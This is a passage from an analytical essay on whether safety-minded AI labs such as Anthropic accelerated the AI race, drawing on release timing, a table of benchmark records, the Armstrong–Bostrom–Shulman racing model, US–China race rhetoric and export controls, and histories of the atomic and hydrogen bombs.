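In Hao's account, the research also helped OpenAI raise money. Microsoft's executives wanted to invest in OpenAI in 2019, but Bill Gates was unimpressed by its game-playing systems and its robotic hand. He wanted a model that could read books and answer questions about science. A few researchers flew to Seattle that April to show him an enlarged GPT-2, which won him over just enough for a billion-dollar deal to go ahead. OpenAI spent much of the money on Microsoft's computers. It needed the investment to train GPT-3 when it did, and Microsoft might not have invested without the language models.

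Anthropic raised its first money largely from people who shared its worries, but then needed more than they could provide. In April 2023, a month after publishing its cautious statement, it told investors it planned to build a model ten times as capable as the best then available, at a cost of a billion dollars over 18 months, according to a pitch document TechCrunch obtained. Amazon later invested $8 billion. Some of this money would presumably have gone to other AI companies, in which case Anthropic redirected spending more than it increased it. But Amazon had no frontier model of its own and might have spent less on the race without Anthropic.

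Christiano has made the best case that the early speed-up was not so bad. If labs had scaled slowly, chips would have kept getting cheaper and more plentiful anyway. Somebody could then have made a sudden jump to much larger models, which would have been more dangerous than gradual progress. People in AI safety call this a hardware overhang. Christiano thinks in hindsight that the effect was real, and that avoiding it was probably worth more than the extra safety research that slower progress would have allowed. But the labs' orders gave Nvidia a reason to make more and better chips, so using the existing chips early also helped create the much larger supply that came later.

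### The model Anthropic held back

The main evidence on the other side is that Anthropic had the first Claude ready in the spring of 2022, months before ChatGPT, but didn't put it on sale until March 2023. If Anthropic had released Claude that summer, it might have started the boom several months early. It gave up a chance to be first in a very large market, which is much better evidence of sincerity than a policy document would be.

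The delay held the field back only until OpenAI released ChatGPT. This somewhat supports P1, because another lab did soon release a chatbot. But that lab was founded for reasons much like Anthropic's, and it used methods that Anthropic's founders had helped develop.

Many people in AI safety took Anthropic's 2023 explanation of why it had delayed releasing Claude to mean that it would avoid releasing anything well ahead of its competitors. That July, it let Claude read about 100,000 tokens (about 75,000 words) at a time, roughly three times as much as ChatGPT could. On 29 February 2024, it released Claude 3 Opus, which took first place from GPT-4 on Epoch AI's general index. Anthropic had therefore stayed behind the frontier for less than a year after its explanation. The lead was tiny, and Anthropic arguably broke no promise, since it had never said publicly that it would stay behind.

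Anthropic's other restraint, leaving capabilities research unpublished, is harder to assess. The company gave a good reason for it in 2023, but as it grew it also gained a commercial reason to keep its methods secret, and outsiders can't tell which reason is behind a decision not to publish. Even when the methods stay secret, releasing a model shows everyone that a better model is possible.

In April 2026, Anthropic again held back a model, Mythos Preview, giving selected partners access before the public. It announced that the model could find software weaknesses by itself. That June, 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious weaknesses, more than three and a half times the highest monthly figure before Mythos, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). This is probably the best example of a careful lab using a lead to protect people. But the lead was short, since GPT-5.5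 made a similar jump in cyber ability in April too, and every other developer learned from Anthropic's announcement what to aim for.

### Copying by Chinese developers

A frontier lab that sells access to its models can also speed up Chinese developers through distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and training their own models on the responses. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic also said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

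These counts come from Anthropic's records, which outsiders can't inspect, and they don't measure how much the copying helped. Jeffrey Ding doubts that Chinese labs depend on large-scale distillation. The scores in Epoch AI's index offer a rough check. By the end of April 2026, MiniMax's best model had 146.8 points, DeepSeek's had 149.2 and Moonshot's had 151.0. MiniMax had the weakest model of the three, even though it had made more than 80 times as many exchanges as DeepSeek. The companies differ in many other ways, and some may have copied other American models too, but the number of exchanges clearly doesn't determine how good a Chinese model is.

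If distillation matters as much as Anthropic says, that is a problem for P4. A careful lab that advances the frontier and sells the result gives Chinese developers a better model to learn from than they would otherwise have had. Anthropic could reply that these developers would learn from OpenAI's models instead, which is true as long as OpenAI's models are nearly as good. Anthropic could also stop the copying almost entirely by keeping its best models in-house, as it did in 2022, but then it would have little revenue to pay for the next one.

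### The frontier without Anthropic

One way to estimate how much Anthropic's presence has mattered since it began to compete is to take its models out of the record and see how long the world would have waited for something better. Epoch AI publishes the necessary release dates and index scores. Four Claude models have set a record in at least one edition of the index, and OpenAI passed the first three. Nobody had passed the fourth, Claude Fable 5, when the table ended in mid-August 2026, but OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, so that record lasted at most 86 days.

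| Anthropic's record | Released | Days until another company passed it | Days until a company other than OpenAI passed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 29 February 2024 | 40 | 75 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 84 | 96 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 0 | 161 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | at most 86 | more than 65 |

Anthropic looks highly replaceable. Without its models, the frontier would have been lower for at most 210 of the roughly 1,270 days between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra, counting only the days until another company passed each Anthropic record. The gap would never have exceeded about 1.2 points, on a scale where GPT-4 scores 126 and Fable 5 scores 162.

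These small differences are uncertain. Epoch AI counts any increase in the estimated score as a new record, however small, and recalculates old scores when it adds benchmarks. Opus 4.6 set a record in the edition Epoch used for a July analysis but not in the September edition, while Fable 5 set one only in the September edition. Neither edition includes a score for Mythos Preview, so Anthropic's lead in 2026 may have begun earlier than the table suggests.

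The last column makes Anthropic look much less replaceable, especially recently. After Opus 4.6, Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese labs took more than five months to produce a better model, and Moonshot was the one that did. Anthropic's excuse therefore depends heavily on OpenAI, and OpenAI could give a similar excuse about Anthropic. As in Parfit's example of the two gunmen, each lab can be nearly redundant because of the other, even if together they are months ahead of everyone else.

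A worse flaw affects both columns. The calculation assumes that OpenAI and the others would have released the same models on the same days if Anthropic hadn't existed, which is what people disagree about. OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex on the same day as Opus 4.6, so the table counts Anthropic's record as lasting zero days. That may mean that Anthropic added nothing, or that the two companies were watching each other closely and neither dared to wait.

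The history of GPT-4 slightly favors the second reading. GPT-4 stayed at the top of the index for 352 days, during which OpenAI released nothing that scored higher. Then Claude 3 Opus overtook it, and OpenAI released a better model 40 days later. That was too little time to train a new model from scratch, but OpenAI may have finished and released one sooner than it otherwise would have. One case is very weak evidence, and internal messages about why companies chose their release dates would be more useful than more benchmark scores.

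### A model of racing and safety

A lab can also make the race more dangerous without making it faster, by giving others a reason to take fewer precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this with a simple game. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. A team's score is c − s, so being safer slows a team down, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability s, the winning team's safety level, and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

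Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the teams don't care who wins, and if e is 1, they think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The number μ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners.

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the best team leads the second by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the second team can win only by choosing a level just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), where e measures the enmity between them. The second team therefore doesn't try to win as long as s is no more than Δ/e. The leader chooses that level, or complete safety if Δ/e is more than 1, so it takes big risks when its lead is small and enmity is high.

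Armstrong and colleagues also solve the game for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that don't even know that. The table uses their formulas to compare two teams with three when e is 0.5.

| What the teams know | Chance of disaster when μ = 1, two teams | Three teams | Chance of disaster when μ = 4, two teams | Three teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
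| Only their own | 56% | 63% | 5% | 3% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 53% | 12% | 17% |

Adding a third team usually makes a disaster more likely, unless skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more competitors. Teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. In 2013, it was reasonable to say that AI developers were close to this state. Now they can compare scores within days of a release, which brings them much closer to knowing each other's capabilities.

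The model has no team that is careful by nature, as a founder might say hers is. Each team sets its safety in response to the competition, and a founder who insists on complete safety will usually lose to a rival of similar ability. She could still help by reducing enmity between teams. In the bottom row with μ = 1, enmity would have to fall from 0.5 to about 0.35 to cancel the effect of a third team. But labs founded out of distrust of the people at an earlier lab seem more likely to raise enmity. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge, but roughly the opposite has happened.

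The model leaves out nearly everything else discussed in this section. It treats each team's capabilities as fixed, so no team learns from another's research or copies its system. In the model, the winner's finish date doesn't affect the outcome, so more time to prepare brings no benefit. It also assumes that one team's safety research can't make another team's system safer, which excludes Anthropic's original reason for existing. The model can therefore show how an extra lab might do harm, but not whether Anthropic has done harm on balance.

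It also assumes that a disaster is equally bad for every team, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which players race however large the shared catastrophe is. When coming second is damaging, waiting loses most of its value, because a lab that waits may lose the prize and then suffer the disaster anyway when somebody else causes it. If this is right, a founder's sincere fear of AI is weak evidence that she will slow down, since someone without that fear may do the same thing in her position.

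### Did the careful labs make others more careful?

Some critics in the AI safety movement call Anthropic's founders "moderate accelerationists". They say the founders repeatedly chose whatever made AI advance faster and then described it as safety work. On this view, Amodei and his colleagues should have been alarmed by the early GPT models and campaigned against scaling, as a few Google researchers later did and lost their jobs for it. The critics also think that having trusted safety researchers in charge made scaling look responsible, so people who would have opposed it at Meta went to work on it at OpenAI and Anthropic.

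The insiders answer that somebody had to show that a company could be both careful and successful. Amodei calls this a "race to the top", in which a lab adopts a good practice and its competitors feel pressure to match it. Some evidence supports this. In September 2023, Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied the release of more capable models to stronger safeguards. OpenAI published a comparable framework that December, and Google DeepMind published one in May 2024. In 2025, with Anthropic's support, California passed a law that requires large developers to publish such frameworks. Anthropic's research has spread too. After Anthropic reported progress in 2023 on finding recognisable concepts inside a language model, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published work with similar methods.

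The order of events fits the insiders' story, but Anthropic was not the only influence. The nonprofit METR had helped develop the idea of such policies, and the British government was asking companies for them before its AI safety summit in November 2023, so rivals might have written them anyway. An insider who says that others would have done the scaling has to explain why others wouldn't also have done the safety work. A decent answer is that scaling makes money and so attracts many people, whereas far fewer have a reason to work on safety. But this applies only to safety work that isn't profitable. Much of what labs call safety, including RLHF, makes a product better, and a profit-seeking company would have done a good deal of it.

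Anthropic's record on regulation is mixed as well. In 2024 it asked California's legislature to narrow an earlier safety bill, and objected in particular to enforcement before any harm had occurred. It later said the benefits of the amended bill probably outweighed its costs. A company competing at the frontier has to keep its investors and customers, which limits how strict a law it can ask for. Some critics think Anthropic's reputation for caution makes strict laws less likely, because politicians assume that responsible people are already managing the risks.

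A rival can easily copy a safety policy, and only its own management obliges it to keep the policy when it becomes expensive. Published frameworks are therefore weak evidence of a race to the top. A competitor giving up revenue because Anthropic had done so first would be much stronger evidence. Anthropic made its clearest sacrifice of that kind when it held back the first Claude, and OpenAI released ChatGPT while Claude was still unreleased.

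## Has talk of a race with China made it more real?

Labs can also speed up a race by talking about one. Suppose a company persuades Washington that China is racing to build superintelligence, Washington restricts China's access to chips, and Beijing responds by spending more on AI than it had planned. The company has then helped create the rival it cites as its reason for hurrying. This would count against P4 even if none of the company's products sped anybody up.

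Critics of race talk have roughly this loop in mind:

1. People at AI companies tell officials that the United States is in a race with China.
2. Washington adopts the description.
3. Policies follow, such as export controls, military spending and lighter regulation.
4. Beijing sees the policies as hostile and invests in response.
5. Americans cite the Chinese investment as proof that there was a race all along.

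This loop can arise even if nobody lies or wants a conflict. In 1978, the political scientist Robert Jervis published the standard analysis of the security dilemma, in which what one state does for its own defence makes another feel threatened and respond in kind. Jervis argued that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending, and when a state can't tell its rival's defensive preparations from offensive ones. AI clearly meets the second condition, because the same chips can train a model for hospitals or for cyberattacks. Nobody knows whether it meets the first, but anyone who expects superintelligence to bring a decisive strategic advantage must think it does. Insiders therefore give China more reason to be afraid when they make bigger claims about what the winner will gain.

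### How Washington came to talk of a race

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the fullest history of this talk, dates American fears of losing to China to 2017, when Beijing published its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The same year, according to a New Yorker report it cites, Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep pace. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch. Two years earlier, Altman had suggested to Musk a Manhattan Project of their own to compete with Google.

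Contractors and large technology companies soon took up the theme. Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that restricting American work in areas like facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. Alexandr Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI, warned a House subcommittee that China was outspending the United States on AI by three to one. Scale AI won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* says the idea of a US-China arms race has been primarily an industry argument against regulation since the mid-2010s. A 2019 commentary from the Carnegie Endowment called the idea "both wrong and counterproductive", while accepting that China's strengths in AI should cause serious concern.

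The idea gained official standing in 2021 through the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by Google's former chief executive, Eric Schmidt. The commission recommended a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. In October 2022, the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them.

People who worried about catastrophic AI had a real part in those controls. Transformer, citing WIRED, traces the key work to several people who had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office. One of them, Jason Matheny, had studied existential risk at Oxford. CSET received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation focused on global catastrophic risks, which had also given OpenAI $30 million. (The foundation has since changed its name, and is Transformer's main funder.)

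But the controls also had older and more ordinary causes. ISDP (2023), a Swedish research institute, notes that the US had already restricted trade with Huawei, and in 2021 with seven Chinese supercomputing organisations that it accused of supporting military modernisation. In April 2022, the Carnegie Endowment wrote that a partial separation of the two countries' technology industries was well under way, with the US government as a primary driver. That June, CSET found that the Chinese army had used American-designed AI chips. The US would probably have restricted some chips even without any talk of superintelligence.

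The best-known insider essays, by Aschenbrenner and Amodei, came out in June and October 2024, more than a year and a half after the controls began. In the years after ChatGPT, the insiders and their allies supplied a theory of why the race mattered so much, which contractors and investors had not relied on. They argued that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that the first country to have it would gain lasting dominance.

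In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, went further than either essayist's company had by calling for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). The call came five months after Aschenbrenner's essays, but the timing doesn't show where the commissioners got the idea.

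The Trump administration kept talking about a race but dropped most of the theory behind it. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 is titled "Winning the Race" and begins with the claim that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. But Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, has called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". David Sacks, who then led AI policy at the White House, defined winning as a world that runs on American technology. People who define it this way want to sell China the chips that those who fear a Chinese superintelligence want to withhold.

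The table separates the main groups by what they said and wanted. It can't show that their lobbying caused the policies in the last column, which the US government may have adopted for its own reasons.

| Who | Their warning | What they wanted | What Washington did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety insiders and their allies | The first country to build AGI could dominate for good | Chip controls, and a lead long enough for safety work | Imposed controls from October 2022, then loosened some |
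| Military contractors | China may put AI into weapons first | More Pentagon spending on AI | Raised the Pentagon's AI request from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024 |
| Investors and social media companies | Regulation will let China take the lead | Fewer rules | Promised in 2025 to remove regulatory barriers |
| OpenAI, in its 2025 comments to the White House | Authoritarian Chinese AI may prevail | Data centres, government customers and looser copyright rules | Promised faster building and more government purchasing |
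| Nvidia | Export controls are misguided | Freedom to sell abroad | Allowed sales of the H200 chip to China |

People have also used the race argument to oppose the precautions that insiders wanted. In 2024, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that California's AI safety bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In May 2026, Capelouto's *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* described China as an "all-purpose bogeyman" used to argue against slowing down, and cited a WIRED report that a group backed by technology figures had paid influencers to present China as a threat.

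The clearest case is the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, who ordered the military to integrate AI into various systems. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes him as saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". (Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the aims people intend.) Hegseth and Amodei agree that the United States must stay ahead, but Amodei wants to use some of the lead to work on alignment, whereas Hegseth would accept worse alignment to protect it. An insider who convinces officials that the country must stay ahead can't choose which of these policies they conclude is right.

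The influence of race talk on American policy is the best-documented part of the loop, and it can speed up Chinese AI development even if Beijing doesn't feel threatened. If officials leave American labs alone and the labs go faster, Chinese labs have something newer to copy. Arbel and Tokson give the example of o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI released it in September 2024 and said little about how it worked. Learning that the approach succeeded was enough for DeepSeek to release R1, which worked in a similar way, four months later.

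### What changed in China

| American event | What followed in China | What was already under way |
|---|---|---|
| Chip controls, October 2022 | Limits on exports of gallium and germanium in 2023, and a $47.5 billion chip fund in May 2024 | A decade-long drive for self-reliance in chips |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | The Politburo stressed general AI in spring 2023, and investors paid for larger models | The 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 |
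| Action plan, July 2025 | The AI Plus policy of August 2025, with targets for adoption | Internet Plus, a similar policy from 2015 |
| Permission to sell the H200 to China | Beijing restricted imports of the chip | The same drive for self-reliance |

The strongest evidence that Beijing responded to American policy comes from chips. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, describes China's restrictions on gallium and germanium, two materials used in chipmaking, as retaliation for American export controls. China also sped up work on its own chipmaking tools, formed new public-private partnerships and changed its tax incentives for research. According to the Atlantic Council's *United States–China semiconductor standoff*, Congress had approved subsidies for American chipmaking two months before the controls. So Beijing saw the United States subsidize its own chip industry while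 holding back China's.

The $47.5 billion fund is harder to interpret, because Werner notes that it was the third round of state investment in chips within a decade. Beijing would presumably have spent something on a third round anyway. But ISDP reports that by 2022 the self-reliance drive had shown "underwhelming progress and rife corruption", and a government might well have cut back such a programme. Beijing instead gave it a great deal of new money, which suggests that the controls mattered, though we don't know how much it would have spent without them.

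China's position on international rules also shows signs of being a response to talk of a race. *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, a legal analysis of the arms-race argument, finds that China's position paper on AI governance supports general principles of responsible development but warns against any framework that might contain China's progress. In November 2023, a Chinese vice minister said that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI. If Beijing suspects that a proposed limit is another way to contain it, a joint halt becomes less likely, which is the loss that h − h′ represents in the second inequality for entry.

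American race talk may also weaken the people in China who would support limits. Samm Sacks, a fellow at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai for the World AI Conference when the White House released its action plan. A Chinese participant in one meeting said the plan's first line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. Xiao, a scholar at Tsinghua University, argues that race language risks deepening mistrust in both countries. Chinese participants have an obvious reason to tell Americans this, but American safety researchers also say that Chinese threats make their own politicians less willing to support limits.

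There is much less evidence that American talk pushed Beijing towards superintelligence. AI Plus, China's main AI policy, came out a month after the American action plan and, as Transformer points out, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. A month is too short to write a national policy, so AI Plus was probably not a response to the action plan. But American companies and officials had been talking about a race for eight years by then, and AI Plus still didn't describe one. China had more time to respond in its five-year plan of March 2026, but that plan only promised to explore paths to general AI.

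The US decision to allow H200 sales to China was a rough test of whether relaxing the export controls would undo their effect. Beijing responded by restricting imports. Its leaders may have wanted self-reliance whatever Washington did, or they may have learned from the earlier controls not to depend on a supplier that had already cut them off. If the second explanation is right, the United States can't undo that effect by lifting the controls.

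### Is the race a fiction?

Scholars had begun to worry about talk of a race within months of the 2017 plan. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) considered the dangers of such talk as well as those of an actual race. They warned that developers might cut corners on safety and that conflict might become more likely. They also wrote that the rhetoric reflected "real shifts in strategy", including the ambitious goals that countries such as China had announced.

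Ó hÉigeartaigh later took a stronger view in *The most dangerous fiction*, a paper that Rendall and colleagues quote. He concluded that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". This claim is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It fits the Chinese government's plans fairly well and leaves room for exceptions such as Eddie Wu of Alibaba. It is also consistent with the two countries competing for markets and military power. In a working paper, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) treats the contest between the superpowers as real and barely controlled, but they could be racing to build up AI in general without China racing to superintelligence.

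The law professors Arbel and Tokson argue that the competition has no finish line and that a lead is hard to keep because AI knowledge leaks. They add that talk of a race may come true through the actions it inspires. They say the race metaphor "manufactures" a security dilemma, since each country's investment looks aggressive to the other. This is plausible, and it would mean that the race is now real, but they don't identify a Chinese decision that would have been different without the talk.

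Rendall and colleagues, who criticize race talk, say China doesn't yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and that neither country has adopted the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. If they are right, years of American talk about a race have not yet produced one, which makes it harder for critics to argue that such talk fuels a race. Critics can still argue that it might do so later, as Rendall and colleagues do. Werner explains why this could happen quickly. If Chinese leaders came to believe the American claim that whoever falls behind in AI will be permanently subjugated, they would have good reason to do whatever it took to catch up or to stop the leader, perhaps by disrupting the production of advanced chips in Taiwan.

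### Experiments on threat and cooperation

If race talk works by frightening people, describing China as a threat should make them less willing to cooperate with it. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports the most relevant experiment, from a 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults. The researchers told every respondent that, according to leading analysts, an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some respondents then read one of three short news articles, which quoted either a National Security Council official on the need to stay ahead of China, Musk on the risk of a catastrophic war, or Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

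Respondents then said whether the United States should invest more in military AI, even if this worsened the arms race, and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some advantages. The nationalist article made little difference to either answer. Only the Musk article had a clear effect, reducing agreement with military investment by 27 percent. Many respondents saw investment and cooperation as compatible. The correlation between the two answers was only −0.05, and 29 percent of those who favoured cooperation also favoured more military investment.

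The experiment did not test the effect of describing an arms race, because all participants, including those who read no article, had already read that one was beginning. It tested only whether a nationalist article adds anything to that description.

A Gallup poll found a larger effect when it asked about a rival's actions. Gallup surveyed 3,128 American adults in the spring of 2025, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025). Support for developing AI weapons was 39 percent, but rose to 53 percent if another country was building them. Strong support roughly doubled, to 25 percent. A security dilemma would produce this pattern in public opinion. The result shows that people respond to what a rival builds, but not whether they would refuse an agreement to stop building.

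Two other studies are less directly relevant. Schweinberger (2022) ran parallel experiments on economic cooperation in both countries and found support for the idea that citizens of the declining power are more critical of cooperation than citizens of the rising one, because they worry about unequal gains. If the same holds for AI, Americans will become less willing to cooperate as their lead shrinks. *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* describes an informal experiment with 42 people from a LessWrong chat group. About half first imagined being an American president who learns of a Chinese AI breakthrough, and then everybody estimated the chances of four kinds of cooperation. The result in the title is the opposite of what the critics would expect, but the group was tiny and unusual, and people can expect cooperation without wanting it.

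Ordinary surveys don't settle the question either. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom preferred international AI regulation to national regulation. Chinese respondents preferred national regulation, and Americans had no clear preference. Rivalry could explain the difference, but so could large countries' expectation that they will write their own rules.

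These studies give little support to the claim that race talk turns the public against cooperation. They are also weak evidence against it, because one short article may affect people's views much less than years of advertisements and speeches. Race talk would also make the race more real mostly by influencing officials in Washington and Beijing, and none of these researchers tested them.

### What insiders can say in reply

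Insiders can answer that Beijing pays attention to what Americans build and refuse to sell, but very little to what they write. This is largely right. Chinese officials became anxious after AlphaGo and again after ChatGPT, and China's measures on chips followed the American export controls. But much of the insiders' writing, including Amodei's, argues for export controls, so it can't easily be separated from a policy that affects even Chinese officials who have never heard of him.

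Some of the writing would also alarm a Chinese official who understood it correctly. Transformer describes the strategy in *Machines of Loving Grace* as a carrot and a stick. Authoritarian countries would either become liberal democracies in exchange for AI's economic benefits or face a superior military. A security dilemma arises when states that only want to be safe misread each other. Here the Communist Party would be correctly reading a plan to end its rule, so reassurance about American motives wouldn't help.

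A better reply is that export controls can slow a rival down even if they make it try harder. Suppose the controls double what Chinese labs pay for computing power, and China responds by raising its spending by half. The labs then have 1.5 ÷ 2, or 75 percent, of the computing power they would have had without the controls. China's current shortage of chips is consistent with this. But suppose the extra spending eventually gives China chips as cheap as the American ones. If the spending continues, Chinese labs will then have 150 percent of what they would have had.

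The case for the controls depends on when powerful AI arrives. If it arrives within a few years, as Amodei expects, the controls will probably have slowed China when it mattered. If it takes 20 years, they may have helped China build the industry it needed. People who think powerful AI is far off have more reason to doubt the controls than the insiders do.

The exceptions Arbel and Tokson concede also support the insiders' argument. They acknowledge that countries have kept leads for decades in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the most advanced chips, because those leads depend on factories, capital and practical skills that are hard to copy. Controls on chips and chipmaking machines therefore protect the part of the American lead that is hardest to copy. That is a reason to hold China back, but not a reason for American labs to hurry. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China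 AI Race*, criticises Washington for combining maximum denial of technology with maximum acceleration at home, but an insider can support the denial without supporting the acceleration.

### What the timing shows

The order of events rules out some simple accusations. The insiders' 2024 essays can't have caused the 2022 controls. American race talk can't have started China's pursuit of AI leadership either, if Transformer is right that the talk began as a reaction to the 2017 plan. And China had been trying to make its own chips for years before Washington cut off the best ones.

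Timing is much less useful for explaining what China did after 2022. The American export controls came in October of that year and ChatGPT in November, so anything Beijing did in 2023 followed both. The kind of response is a better clue. Limits on mineral exports and money for chipmaking are natural responses to export controls, while the Politburo's new interest in general AI is a natural response to ChatGPT. Most likely, Beijing became interested in general AI because of ChatGPT and learned from the controls not to rely on American chips. Both could have happened without anyone in Beijing reading an insider's essay, though people who shared the essayists' fears had helped write the controls.

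## Was the same argument right in earlier arms races?

Nobody can yet check what China would do if American labs stopped, but historians can check some earlier fears about rivals, because governments have since opened part of their records. In each of the four cases below, one side built or expanded a weapons program at least partly because it believed the other was doing so, or soon would.

### The German atomic bomb

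In 1939, physicists had good reason to fear a German atomic bomb, since German scientists had been the first to split a heavy nucleus. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist working in England, decided that the only way to stop Hitler from using such a bomb was for the Allies to have one too and threaten to retaliate. *Leaving Manhatten Project* (Miller, 2005) quotes Rotblat's later account that he never imagined the Allies would use theirs. On this reasoning, the Allies needed a bomb but didn't need to build it first.

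By June 1942, Germany had decided against a crash programme to build an atomic bomb. Drawing on secondary histories, Belfield (2022) gives three reasons in *Are you really in a race?*. The armaments minister and the physicists expected the work to take three or four years, too long to affect the war. Raw materials and workers were scarce. And Werner Heisenberg, the project's leading scientist, couldn't guarantee that a nuclear explosion wouldn't ignite the atmosphere. The decision came six months before the first chain reaction in Chicago, so the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the bomb, did most of its work without a serious German competitor.

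Rotblat joined the project's laboratory at Los Alamos but soon began to doubt that he should be there, because the Americans were taking so long that the Germans seemed unlikely to finish first. He stayed in case the Germans found a shortcut, according to remarks in *Joseph Rotblat*. Towards the end of 1944 he learned that they had abandoned their project long before, and he resigned. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview* calls him the only scientist to leave for moral reasons.

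*Rotblat Account* describes why Rotblat's colleagues at Los Alamos stayed. The most common reason was curiosity about whether their calculations were right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought most scientists there had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let others decide how to use it. The intelligence chief insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving, so his resignation couldn't start an argument.

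In March 1944, General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, remarked at dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, then American allies. Gwern, in *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, says that once the project's leaders obviously had no competitor, they should have asked what they would do after winning. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, helped greatly by spies in the American project. Belfield guesses that the Manhattan Project brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade.

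A reader of Belfield's essay objected that this is hindsight, and that even a modest chance of Hitler having the only atomic bomb was worth guarding against. Belfield largely agrees, and calls the scientists' original decision arguably right. Rotblat wrote that he couldn't promise to behave differently if the same situation arose again. But the fear of Hitler was a much better reason to start the project than to continue it in 1945, when Germany was beaten and the bomb was still untested.

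### The hydrogen bomb

After the Soviet test of August 1949, the US Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers whether to start an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb, known as the Super. The bomb would use an atomic explosion to fuse light nuclei, and its power would be limited only by what a plane or ship could carry. The General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, unanimously advised against an all-out effort, although it thought such an effort had a better than even chance of succeeding within five years.

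Six of the eight members who took part said the United States should never build the Super. They answered the argument that the Russians might build one anyway by saying that an American Super wouldn't deter the Russians from trying. They added that if the Russians ever used theirs, the United States could retaliate to comparable effect with atomic bombs. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted Washington to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop such weapons. They thought existing instruments would very probably detect a test by any country that broke the pledge. This was reasonable, since American scientists had just detected the Soviet atomic test from its fallout.

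President Truman rejected the committee's advice and announced on 31 January 1950 that work would continue. A small team of Soviet theorists had already been studying the problem since 1946, according to Goncharov's *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program*. In March 1948 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist spying for Moscow, handed over a detailed description of the American design. Soviet leaders took it as evidence that the Americans might be making major advances, and that June they ordered a formal study of their own. One of the new recruits, Andrei Sakharov, soon invented a different design, the Layer Cake, with alternating layers of uranium and fusion fuel.

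Even so, Lavrenti Beria, the secret police chief who oversaw the project, made no new administrative decisions on the hydrogen bomb between a conference in June 1949 and the day of Truman's announcement. Within four days of the announcement, a high-level committee discussed how to speed up the work, and on 26 February the government ordered the laboratories to build a bomb by 1954, according to Goncharov in *The Race Accelerates*. After the first large American thermonuclear test, in November 1952, Beria demanded "every effort" from his scientists. They tested the Layer Cake in August 1953, and it yielded about 400 kilotons.

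The American Bravo test of March 1954 showed Soviet scientists that a much more powerful design was possible. They worked out its main principle that March and April and tested a bomb of that kind in November 1955.

P1 was therefore partly true. The Soviet Union was working on a hydrogen bomb before Truman made his decision, and would probably have continued whatever he decided. But the United States was partly driving the race, because its decisions and tests repeatedly sped up the Soviet project.

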